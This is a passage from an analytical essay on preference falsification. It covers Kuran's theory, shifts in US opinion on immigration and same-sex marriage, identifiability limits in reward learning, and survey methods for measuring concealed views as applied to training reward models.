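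Bursztyn and colleagues found that participants who expected the surveyor to see their decision were significantly less likely to accept the offer than those who did not, a difference that measures concealment. This difference disappeared when the researchers led participants to think Trump was more popular, and also after his actual victory. People had learned something from the election about how many of their neighbors might share their views. Chicago magazine's *How President Trump Is Eroding Norms* quotes the researchers as saying that such a change can happen in "a matter of weeks, if not days."

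A second experiment measured how harshly people judge others for their views. It used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another and can punish them by giving less. Participants judged someone less harshly for publicly expressing a view they disagreed with if most people around that person held it. Local popularity made no such difference when the view was held privately. The social penalty for speaking had therefore fallen along with the fear of it. In Kuran's equations, this is a change in reputational utility without a change in private preferences.

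The anonymous choices make this the clearest example of disclosure among the five cases. They also pose a problem for anyone who wants to align an AI system with private preferences because they seem more genuine. Before the election, a model fitted to anonymous choices would have scored the anti-immigration donation higher than a model fitted to observed ones, and would have better predicted what people were about to do in public. Whether a developer should want an AI system to act on that score is a separate question, and many people would say that the old norm against xenophobia did some good.

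The effect was also narrower than it might seem. After the election, Kuran wrote that a wider cascade to the right was possible, in which some people would reveal their real views on immigration and new pressure from the right would lead others to conceal theirs. In a later interview with Kuran, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Mounk observes that this had clearly not happened. In Gallup's national surveys, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 38 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2020. This decline is compatible with the effect, because people in strongly pro-Trump states can become more outspoken while the country as a whole grows more favorable to immigrants.

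Kuran offers Turkey as an example of a more complete shift. Decades of state control over Islam caused resentment that many people hid, and a movement that appealed to them brought Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power early this century. According to Kuran, the movement then became repressive itself, and religiosity has since fallen massively. If so, retraining a model on what Turks said after the first shift would have replaced one set of falsified preferences with another.

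### American opinion on immigration since 2024

National opinion on immigration later changed much faster. Gallup has asked Americans since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level, and since 2001 whether it is a good thing for the country. Gallup (2026) gives these figures for its summer surveys:

| Year | Want less immigration | Want more immigration | Call immigration a good thing |
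|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 percent | 33 percent | 75 percent |
| 2022 | 38 percent | 27 percent | 70 percent |
| 2023 | 41 percent | 26 percent | 68 percent |
| 2024 | 55 percent | 16 percent | 64 percent |
| 2025 | 30 percent | 26 percent | 79 percent |
| 2026 | 29 percent | 31 percent | 73 percent |

The share who wanted less immigration rose for four years in a row and in 2024 reached its highest level since October 2001. It then fell 25 points in one year. This is the largest change between consecutive surveys in the series, exceeding the 17-point rise between June and October 2001, when the September 11 attacks took place. Sampling error of about four points cannot explain the drop, and neither can cohort replacement, which changes less than 2 percent of adults in a year.

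The timing suggests a reaction to policy. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and pursued strict enforcement, and unauthorized border crossings fell to their lowest level in decades, as Axios' *Americans warm to immigration as Trump ramps up deportations* (2025) reports. Political scientists compare this kind of response to a thermostat. People ask for more of something when they think there is too little, and for less once policy has moved far enough.

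A thermostatic response can occur without any change in what people ultimately want. Suppose someone would like a million immigrants a year to enter the country. They will ask for a decrease when two million are arriving, for the present level when one million are, and for an increase when the number falls to half a million. Gallup's question about levels records the difference between the person's ideal and the current situation:

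relative preference = preferred level − actual level

If the actual level falls below one million, a person who still prefers one million can change their answer from "decrease" to "increase." This is neither disclosure nor conversion, because the person concealed nothing and their ideal did not change.

Views on enforcement changed as we would expect if this explanation is right. Support for hiring significantly more Border Patrol agents fell from 76 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025 and 49 percent in 2026. Some people who had wanted more enforcement presumably thought there was now enough. Support for deporting all immigrants in the country illegally fell from 47 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025 and was about the same in 2026.

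Party politics probably mattered too. The proportion of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88 percent in 2024 to 48 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*. Gallup attributes the drop to the fall in illegal immigration, the change of administration and shifting political messages, and suggests that some Republicans felt the problem was being dealt with. But loyalty to the party in power cannot be the whole explanation, since the share of independents who called immigration a good thing also rose, from 66 percent in 2024 to 80 percent in 2025, before slipping to 73 percent.

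Thermostatic responses to policy don't explain everything either. Someone with fixed views on whether immigration is a good thing should in principle give the same answer before and after a policy change, because the question isn't about the level of immigration. Yet the share of Republicans who called immigration a good thing rose by 25 points in 2025 and fell by 14 the next year. Some may have been judging current events rather than immigration itself. Others may have changed their minds, or followed their party's messages first one way and then the other.

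Disclosure is a less likely explanation. Many Republicans would have had to hide their acceptance of current immigration levels in 2024 and then feel free to admit it in 2025, just as a president of their own party was campaigning against immigration. Social pressure among Republicans probably discouraged that admission, though the surveys include no anonymous measure that would rule disclosure out.

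A better measure of hidden preferences would therefore have done little to help forecast this reversal. A forecaster would have needed to know how people's answers depend on policy, and to foresee what the policy would be. An ordinary preference model has neither kind of information. A model fitted to answers from the summer of 2024 would learn that most Americans wanted less immigration, but not that this preference depended on how much immigration there was.

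### Causes compared

Hidden preferences explain the Saudi and 2016 results well, and they largely explain the East German revolution. They may have contributed to the change on same-sex marriage, but they probably had little to do with the immigration reversal.

| Shift | Size and speed | What people or past trends suggested | Most likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | Leipzig marches grew from 5,000 to over 300,000 people in six weeks | 23 percent of West Germans thought unification certain or probable | Disclosure, with some conversion as people learned more about the government |
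| US support for same-sex marriage | Up 44 points in 26 years, then down 6 points by 2026 | The earlier trend pointed to 78 percent in 2026, against an actual 65 percent | Cohort replacement and changed answers, in unknown proportions of disclosure and conversion |
| Saudi men and women's work | More job applications and interviews by wives within four months | Most men underestimated other men's support | Disclosure once men learned what others thought, perhaps with some conformity |
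| Anti-immigrant expression, 2016 | The gap between anonymous and observed choices closed within weeks | Kuran thought a wider cascade possible, but none followed | Disclosure |
| US opinion on immigration, 2024–26 | The share wanting less immigration fell 25 points in one year | Four yearly rises pointed to continued opposition | Reaction to policy and fewer border crossings, along with party messages |

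## What a reward model learns from people who conceal their preferences

Researchers could measure concealment in Saudi Arabia and in the 2016 election study because they had private answers as well as public behavior. A reward model's training data seldom include both. Without both, a developer cannot tell concealment from sincere agreement, no matter how many choices the data contain.

### Two societies with the same data

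Suppose that people choose between answers A and B, and that their choices depend on which answer they privately prefer and on how much social pressure there is to pick A. Log-odds provide a common scale for the two influences. They are the logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B. If 90 percent choose A, the log-odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, which is also the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. If the two influences simply add up, then

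log-odds of choosing A = v + s

where v is the private preference for A over B and s is the pressure toward A.

A reward model is fitted to the choices alone, so its score gap settles at v + s. If everyone in the data chose under the same pressure, all pairs of values with the same sum fit equally well. These two societies have very different private preferences but the same sum:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 |
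|---|---|---|
| Private preference for A (v) | +2.2 | −1 |
| Pressure toward A (s) | 0 | +3.2 |
| Share choosing A under present pressure | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Share choosing A under half the pressure | 90 percent | 65 percent |
| Share choosing A with no pressure | 90 percent | 27 percent |

Both societies produce the same reward model, although most people in society 2 would pick B in a secret ballot. Even ten million more choices under the present pressure would not distinguish the societies, but a hundred choices under half the pressure almost certainly would, because the expected shares are 65 and 90 percent and the standard error is at most about 5 points.

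Someone who knew that the pressure had halved could also work out both unknowns. In society 2 the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.6, so half the pressure adds 1.6 and the full pressure adds 3.2, which leaves a private preference of −1. If the observer knew only that the pressure had eased, the private preference could be at most 0.6, so at most 65 percent would privately prefer A. Even with data from a single setting, an observer who knew that nobody was pushing people toward B could conclude that private support for A is at most 90 percent in either society.

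In this example, an outsider sets the pressure. In Kuran's theory, the pressure depends on how many people are openly on each side, which can make the two societies diverge much further. Suppose the pressure in society 2 is 4 × (2p − 1), where p is the share of people visibly choosing A. At 90 percent, the pressure is 3.2, as before, so choices stay where they are. But if a scandal pushes the visible share down to 75 percent, below the tipping point of about 79 percent, the pressure weakens each round and then turns against A, until fewer than 1 percent choose it. That is far below the 27 percent who privately prefer A, because most of them now conceal that preference. In society 1, where nobody feels any pressure, the share would return to 90 percent after the scandal.

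### Formal results on inferring preferences

Three sets of theorems clarify which assumptions this argument needs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about people's goals without knowing how their behavior departs from those goals. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's biases, and could also contain a habit of telling people what they want to hear.

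In this setting, the observer knows exactly how the person acts in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof is trivial, since one can define a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward function is. The observed behavior therefore rules out no reward function.

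Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't identify their preferences. If a planner and a reward function together explain what a person does, so does the opposite reward function paired with a planner that acts on the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. This second explanation is about as simple as the first. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

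These results allow for every conceivable planner, so preferences may still be knowable once we rule some planners out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the restrictions we need "normative assumptions" and argue that we cannot get them from observation alone. The two-society example makes two such assumptions, that pressure adds to private preference and that private preference stays the same when the pressure changes. Because of these assumptions, easing the pressure reveals private preferences in the example, whereas no further observation would reveal them in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting.

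The assumption that private preferences stay fixed is disputable, because people who adapt to an audience are not always hiding something. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. Someone who swears only among friends may sincerely think that swearing at work is wrong, yet would behave just like someone who wants to swear at work but fears the boss. A developer who adopts Kuran's secret-ballot standard is making a normative choice that data cannot show to be right.

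*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to reach a more hopeful conclusion. It examines how much unlimited data would reveal about the rewards in tasks that consist of many steps, each with its own reward. If labelers compare stretches of behavior of any length, and make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, their choices determine the reward for every step that can occur. The mistakes are useful because labelers make them more often when two stretches are close in value. Labelers who never made a mistake would reveal which stretch is better but not by how much.

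This theorem assumes that the algorithm has the right model of the labeler, and Skalse and colleagues leave wrong models to future work. A model that leaves out social pressure is wrong when labelers are under such pressure. Unlimited data would still determine the score gap exactly, but the gap would be 2.2 for both societies.

Skalse and colleagues also consider learning a reward function in one environment and using it in another, where the same actions have different consequences. Many reward functions fit a set of demonstrations equally well, and for actions whose consequences have changed, these functions can imply any expected reward in the new environment. This result applies to demonstrations, not to comparisons between stretches of behavior, and it depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. Within those limits, the end of a repressive regime is a similar case,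 because speaking out no longer leads to punishment. Records of who kept quiet under the regime may therefore be little help in predicting who will do so after it ends.

A further theorem shows that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, if each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves open. Combining public choices with secret ballots could reduce ambiguity in this way.

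Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, come closest to addressing concealment. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model. Their examples include the annotator's identity and instructions, and the presence of an audience would also count. They prove that with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a standard preference model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

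This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because the majority slightly prefer other content, even though the grant matters a great deal to the minority. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context alone.

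None of this requires anyone to conceal anything, and average benefit is not the same as private preference. The average covers the contexts that occur in the data, so if everyone in the data is under the same pressure, the average fully reflects it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe conditions under which a standard model ranks answers by the average. The main condition is that hidden context affects every answer with the same kind of random noise. Even if Society 2 met these conditions perfectly, the model would still rank A above B.

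They also propose detecting hidden context by giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested this method on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the researchers used only the helpfulness data, 77 percent when they used only the harmlessness data, and 53 percent when they combined the two. The method thus detected the mix of standards, although its input didn't indicate which one applied to which pair. But it can detect only context that varies within the data. Any method that uses only the choices must produce the same result for society 1 as for society 2.

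Ranking by Borda count also means that annotators can sometimes influence the model more by misreporting their preferences than by stating them honestly. Such misreporting differs from preference falsification because it doesn't involve social pressure, so it could continue even after everyone felt free to speak.

### The Lucas critique

Economists face a similar problem when they forecast the effects of government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behavior depends on the policy they expect. For example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government tried to exploit this by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would then be no lower than before.

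The score gap of 2.2 is a relationship of this kind, and it predicts people's choices well as long as the pressure on them lasts. Developers usually test a reward model on choices held out from the same dataset, so the model for society 2 would pass as easily as the model for society 1. The immigration reversal shows that the critique also applies where nobody conceals anything, since answers to Gallup's question about immigration levels depended on the policy at the time.

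Followers of Lucas try to estimate things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes, and derive behavior from them. Private preferences are the obvious candidate here, though they may not be entirely stable if Kuran is right that falsification eventually changes what people want. The critique also doesn't predict how large a model's error will be after a change of regime, and for society 1 there would be no error.

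### Whether paid raters conceal their views

How much this argument matters for reward models depends on whether the people who supply the choices are under pressure. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the public, so they have little reason to fear what their neighbors would think. But the company that commissions the work, known as the requester, can often see their answers and refuse to pay for them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94 percent of crowdworkers have had work rejected or not been paid for it. It also notes that workers tend to see requesters as better informed and to judge from the requester's standpoint instead of resolving ambiguities themselves.

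*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which draws on interviews with 43 data workers in Argentina and Venezuela, describes a worker named Gonzalo who labeled hateful posts on social media. He explained that requesters would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would, and that they mark answers as wrong if they depart from the requesters' standards. A worker in this position has a financial reason to choose labels he disagrees with.

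Workers who label hate speech by the requesters' definition rather than their own come close to preference falsification, but their task is to apply that definition, not to give an opinion. The labels mislead only if a developer later treats them as evidence of what the workers themselves find hateful. Most of the workers interviewed at an Argentine company said that if they were unsure about instructions, they would go along with the requester, who knew what the system was for. They were deferring to someone they thought better informed, which need not involve hiding a view.

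*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and concludes that workers in precarious jobs prioritize complying with the requester over giving their honest subjective judgment, to avoid economic penalties. The review covers annotation in general, and there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress and distress change which answers raters prefer, and they give a plan for testing this. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Their mathematical argument also applies to social pressure. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of influences that are independent across raters and cancel out on average, but it does not remove influences that push most raters in the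 same direction for a long time, even when each rater works independently. Agreement among raters is therefore no evidence that they are sincere.

Consistent answers are no better evidence of what raters actually prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did. The more consistent raters may have held stricter views, or they may always have given the answer the task seemed to call for.

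Researchers could test for concealment directly by assuring a random half of the raters that nobody could link their answers to them, reminding the others that the requester could, and comparing the labels. None of these works reports such a test. They show that some raters have a motive to hide their views, but not how often raters of chatbot answers hide them or on which topics.

### Whether varied data solve the problem

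The argument so far assumes that all the choices come from people under the same pressure, but real data may be more varied. People express opinions under their own names and anonymously, at work and at home, in countries with and without censorship. Since a change in pressure distinguishes the two societies, a large and varied dataset might already contain the information a reward model needs.

Variation in pressure helps only if the data indicate how much pressure people were under when they made each choice. Suppose that half of the choices from society 2 were made under full pressure and half under none. On average, 58 percent choose A, and a model fitted to the pooled data gives a score gap of 0.34. A society with no pressure in which 58 percent sincerely preferred A would produce the same result. If the data recorded the setting of each choice, the difference between 90 percent in one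 setting and 27 percent in the other would be obvious.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a related result for machine learning in general. In their example, a model predicts a label from two features, using pooled data from two environments. The first feature matches the label 75 percent of the time and the second 85 percent. The first may be equally reliable in both environments, while the second matches 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. Or the second may be equally reliable in both, while the first matches 70 percent of the time in one and 80 percent in the other. The pooled data are identical in the two cases, so they cannot show which feature will remain reliable in a new environment.

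Lin and colleagues also tested this with images of colored digits. One method was designed to infer the environments from the pooled data. Under new conditions, it was right 67 percent of the time when shape was the stable feature, but only 18 percent when color was. A method that was given the correct environments scored 66 and 85 percent, respectively.

Preference datasets rarely include the equivalent information about pressure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice. Many include the time, but they do not reliably identify the rater, and they usually lack records of workload or what the rater had seen before. Lin and colleagues show that even imperfect clues, such as time or location, can be enough under certain conditions. Text can also contain clues to its audience that a language model may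 learn to use, since people write differently on an anonymous forum than in a company newsletter.

Even if the setting is known, people who post anonymously may hold different views from those who speak up in meetings, so the difference between what people say in the two settings may not be due to pressure alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyze a similar problem in chatbot data. Medical experts tend to ask specialized questions and to like detailed answers, so a model that ignores expertise can misjudge how other users would react to the same answers.

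Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that if two factors always occur together, their effects can't be separated. This could happen with a topic on which people feel watched wherever they are. The more dangerous an opinion is, the fewer people will express it freely anywhere, so the variation needed to separate the effects is likely to be scarcest where people conceal the most.

Following the same people across settings would remove the differences between speakers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which answers have the highest average reward across different types of people, but that an approximate correction is possible if each choice comes with a second one by the same person. The types in that paper differ in taste, not in the pressure they face, but linked choices would help here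 for a similar reason. If people pick A in a meeting and B on a confidential form the same afternoon, differences between speakers cannot explain the change.

The objection therefore holds for data that identify the audience, follow the same people across audiences, and include settings with little pressure. Without such data, developers would have to vary how private people's answers are, which would be one form of the targeted interventions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend for collecting preference data.

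## Measuring what people conceal and using it in training

Survey researchers have studied how to measure concealed views for decades, and developers who want to vary the privacy of preference data can use their methods. These methods can estimate how many people hold a hidden view, but much less precisely than an ordinary survey question.

### The list experiment

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group reads a few harmless items, and each person reports only how many of them apply. The other group reads the same list with one sensitive item added. The difference between the groups estimates how many people the sensitive item applies to:

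estimated share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). In the January survey, people who saw a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average. When the list also included Vladimir Putin, the average was 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent who said so when asked directly.

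The estimate is correct if people report their true totals and the added item doesn't change how they respond to the others. Anyone who reports that all of the items apply, or that none do, reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless items that seldom all apply to the same person.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error, depends on how much people's counts vary. If the variance is about 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 4.5 percentage points. If all 2,000 people were asked directly, it would be at most √(0.25/2,000), or about 1.1 points. The list experiment would need about 32,000 people to match that precision, because only half of the respondents see the sensitive item and the other items add noise.

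Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, get a similar result, 4.1 points against 1.1, from typical values in past list experiments. A direct question can therefore come closer to the truth even if some people lie. According to the article's *Errata*, a list experiment with 2,000 people is the better choice only if lying shifts the direct answer by more than 3.9 points, or more than 5.6 points with 1,000 people. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues analyzed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two different lists and adding the sensitive item to one of them at random.

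### Hidden identities and hidden prejudice

Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, tested whether anonymity is enough to make people candid. In November 2012 they recruited 2,516 people through an online labor market, who took part on their own computers and never gave their names. Half of them counted how many of four statements were true of them, such as having played video games as a child, and then answered a sensitive question directly. The other half had the sensitive item as a fifth statement on their list and reported only the total.

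| Answer | Asked directly | List estimate | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3 percent | 18.6 percent | +7.3 (3.6) |
| Attracted to people of the same sex | 13.9 percent | 15.3 percent | +1.3 (3.6) |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2 percent | 27.4 percent | +10.1 (3.8) |
| Unhappy to have a lesbian, gay or bisexual manager | 16.2 percent | 27.0 percent | +10.8 (3.8) |
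| Discrimination in hiring should not be illegal | 14.4 percent | 24.7 percent | +10.3 (3.3) |
| Against same-sex marriage | 18.8 percent | 23.0 percent | +4.2 (3.2) |
| Against adoption by gay couples | 12.9 percent | 18.8 percent | +5.9 (3.4) |
| People can change their orientation by choice | 22.2 percent | 15.2 percent | −7.0 (3.5) |

The sample was younger, more educated and more liberal than the country, so the differences are more informative than the levels. The same population appears to have concealed both gay identity and hostility to gay people. A single measure of "pressure toward tolerance" could not describe both, so a model of social pressure has to let that pressure vary by topic.

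These figures also bear on Sunstein's suggestion that many heterosexual supporters of same-sex marriage were "closeted." Hidden support would have made the difference for same-sex marriage negative. The 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so there was little hidden support in this liberal sample by 2012. People may still have hidden their support earlier, when they had more reason to.

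### When longer lists lower the count

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the Russian experiments between 2020 and 2022 and found much larger gaps than in 2015. Taken at face value, the results implied that many Russians were only pretending to support Putin. But they also ran placebo experiments, adding a name that Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

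| Added name | Other items on the list | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2022 | Past leaders | 84 percent | 63 percent | −21 |
| Putin, June 2022 | Everyday statements | 84 percent | 55 percent | −29 |
| Castro, June 2022 | Foreign leaders | 54 percent | 40 percent | −14 |
| Castro, June 2022 | Everyday statements | 54 percent | 23 percent | −31 |
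| Brezhnev, June 2021 | Past leaders | 61 percent | 39 percent | −22 |
| Navalny, February 2021 | Other politicians | 20 percent | 21 percent | +1 |

Few Russians can have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro, so the gap for him probably arose because people undercount when a list is longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. If this affects Putin and Castro equally, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points of concealed opposition to Putin with the lists of leaders and −2 with the everyday statements. Both figures are within sampling error of zero. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as polls suggested, but they don't rule out some concealment.

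The result for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader whom the government had just arrested, complicates this correction. People may have undercounted him too, with hidden support offsetting the undercount, in which case he was more popular than he seemed. Undercounting may instead vary from one name to another, in which case we can't use any placebo to determine how much to subtract for Putin.

Undercounting could also produce some of the findings on sexuality. Coffman and colleagues studied eight sensitive answers, five of which were a "no," such as answering "no" when asked whether one is heterosexual. An undercount makes such answers look more common than they are, and all five rose. Of the three sensitive answers that were a "yes," one rose clearly, one hardly changed and one fell. They conclude that the method works better when the sensitive answer is "no." Seven of their eight placebo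 tests showed no significant effect, so undercounting was probably much weaker than in Russia. Undercounting also cannot explain why more people reported a same-sex experience.

Across many studies, concealment is usually modest. Blair and colleagues find that people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average and understated vote buying by 8 points. Average concealment of prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation was indistinguishable from zero, unlike the 10-point differences on gay managers and hiring. Undercounting would inflate the estimate for authoritarian regimes and understate concealment on the other topics. Still, if most concealment is below 10 points, as Blair and colleagues conclude, it can hide which side has a majority only when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

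### Randomized response and private answers

Randomized response uses chance, rather than a list, to hide each person's answer. Suppose a company asks 2,000 employees whether they want to end its Friday drinks. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer that question truthfully, and those who get tails say whether their mother was born in the first half of the year, which is true for about half of people. Nobody else knows which question a "yes" refers to.

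If 55 percent say "yes," the employees who got tails account for about 25 points. The other 30 points come from the half who got heads, so about 60 percent want to end the drinks. In general, if a share h of people answer the sensitive question and a share q would say "yes" to the harmless one,

estimated share = (share saying "yes" − (1 − h) × q) / h

The standard error here is about 2.2 points, half that of the list experiment. But the method works only if people follow the coin even when it makes them look guilty. If one in five of those who should say "yes" say "no" to be safe, only 44 percent say "yes," and the estimate falls from 60 to 38 percent, so the hidden majority goes undetected. Coffman and colleagues cite evidence that some participants do disobey the randomizing device for this reason, and that people trust randomized response less than list experiments.

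A simpler approach is to ask everyone the same question and randomly vary who can see the answer, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with donations before the 2016 election. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between the groups' answers has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. This approach measures the effect of only one audience, and it works only if people believe the promise of privacy. Participants in the sexuality study apparently held back even though they were anonymous, so anonymous answers may reveal only part of what people conceal. Survey researchers have tried to make privacy more convincing with secret ballots, screens between interviewer and respondent, and recorded questions played over headphones.

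Blair and colleagues argue that a person distorts an answer only if they have someone in mind, think that someone can at least roughly infer the answer, believe they know which answer is preferred, and expect bad consequences if they don't give it. Hiding the labels from the public therefore won't make a paid rater more candid if the rater is worried about the company that commissioned the work. Similarly, using an AI interviewer removes the human interviewer from the audience but not the organization that keeps the transcript. Researchers could measure how AI interviewers affect candor by randomly assigning people to human or AI interviewers and comparing both groups with a list experiment.

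AI predictions can make survey estimates more precise, but they don't make respondents more candid. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted people's answers from census data, then used actual respondents' answers to correct the average error. For estimates of averages, predictors trained on survey data improved precision about as much as adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents would, and language models improved it less. Because the correction moves the estimate toward what respondents said, it doesn't remove the bias that arises when they conceal their views.

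### Asking about other people

People may say about their friends what they would not say about themselves. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) asked respondents what percentage of their social contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. The researchers averaged the answers over national samples and compared them with respondents' answers to the usual question about their own vote.

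In one poll of 1,822 Americans before the 2016 election, the average error in the candidates' vote shares was 3.3 points with the usual question and 1.6 with the question about contacts. In another poll, of 2,229 people, the error fell only from 2.3 to 2.2 points. For the 2017 French presidential runoff, it fell from 4.2 to 1.9 points.

With the social-circle question, the error in the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump rose from 0.9 to 4.4 points in the first American poll and from 3.6 to 6.0 in the second. In the second poll, the social-circle answers correctly gave Trump a majority in the Electoral College, but they put him 3.9 points ahead in a popular vote that he lost by 2.1. In 2020 the question again did better than the standard one on the popular vote but wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, as Galesic (2020) acknowledges. According to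 CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), an article from Galesic's research institute, the social-circle question has now outperformed the standard one in eight elections. In Austria in 2024, its average error was 1.9 points, compared with 3 for the standard question.

The question about contacts may improve forecasts for reasons other than revealing concealed views. Respondents also report on people the poll never reached, which effectively enlarges the sample. Contacts can also influence respondents' own intentions. Among 1,263 Americans whom researchers followed from August 2016, reports about contacts had turned toward Trump by September, while respondents' own stated intentions still favored Clinton. Changes in people's circles predicted later changes in their own intentions. Some respondents may have been hiding a preference for Trump, but others may have developed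 one later under their friends' influence.

The method assumes that people know what their contacts privately think. That is reasonable if voters hide a preference from pollsters but tell their friends. The assumption fails under pluralistic ignorance, when people misjudge what others privately think. The Saudi men, for example, underestimated even their neighbors' support for women working.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed, also asks about others, but it uses the answers to reward honesty. Each person gives their own view and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for a view is

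score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30 percent of employees say they want to end the drinks, although the average prediction was 15 percent. Those who said so score ln(0.30/0.15), or about +0.7. Everyone else scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.2, if we ignore small differences caused by averaging. A separate bonus for accurate predictions gives people a reason to take the forecasting seriously.

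People do best by answering honestly because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. An employee who dislikes the drinks might guess that 25 percent agree, and expect colleagues who like the drinks to guess a lower figure. The employee therefore expects the average guess to be too low, which would make the honest answer "surprisingly common." This works even for people who believe they are in a minority. The guarantee holds only if the sample is large and people have similar background beliefs and expect others to be honest too.

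*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize these, and the paper reports that paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. But admitting that you don't recognize a brand is far less risky than revealing an unpopular opinion. The truth serum does not hide anyone's answer, so if the manager can read it, a small payment is unlikely to make up for the risk. People's predictions of how others will answer are still useful, because comparing them with anonymous answers shows whether people misjudge what others think.

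### A reward model with a private term and a pressure term

Developers could build the comparison of private and observed answers into the training of a reward model. They would randomly assign each comparison to a known level of privacy and record it with the label. The model would then give each answer two numbers, a private value v and a pressure value s, and predict choices with

log-odds of choosing A over B = (v_A − v_B) + c × (s_A − s_B)

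Here c is 0 when nobody can trace the choice and 1 when the usual audience can see it. The training penalty for wrong predictions is the same as for an ordinary reward model. If the training data includes choices at both levels of privacy, the model could tell apart the two societies whose public choices were identical.

Random assignment matters because raters who choose to work anonymously may differ from those who do not. The developer also needs a setting that is truly private. If a fifth of the pressure remains because raters doubt the promise of privacy, 41 percent of society 2 will choose A in "private" instead of 27 percent, and the model will record 41 percent as the real support for A. It will still identify the majority correctly but will understate the size of that majority. For a few important topics, developers could check the private term against a list experiment. A list experiment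 with 2,000 people would usually detect a 14-point error, provided that placebo lists show no undercounting.

A third, intermediate level of privacy would help test the formula. If half the pressure remains at that level, the log-odds should lie halfway between their private and public values. If they don't, either that level doesn't halve the pressure or pressure and private preference don't simply add up. The formula would also be more credible if one value of c fit many unrelated topics.

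Such a model would need about 1,600 labels in each setting to reliably detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent. Preference datasets often have only a few labels per prompt, so the model would have to estimate pressure for whole topics and would miss pressure that applies only to particular answers.

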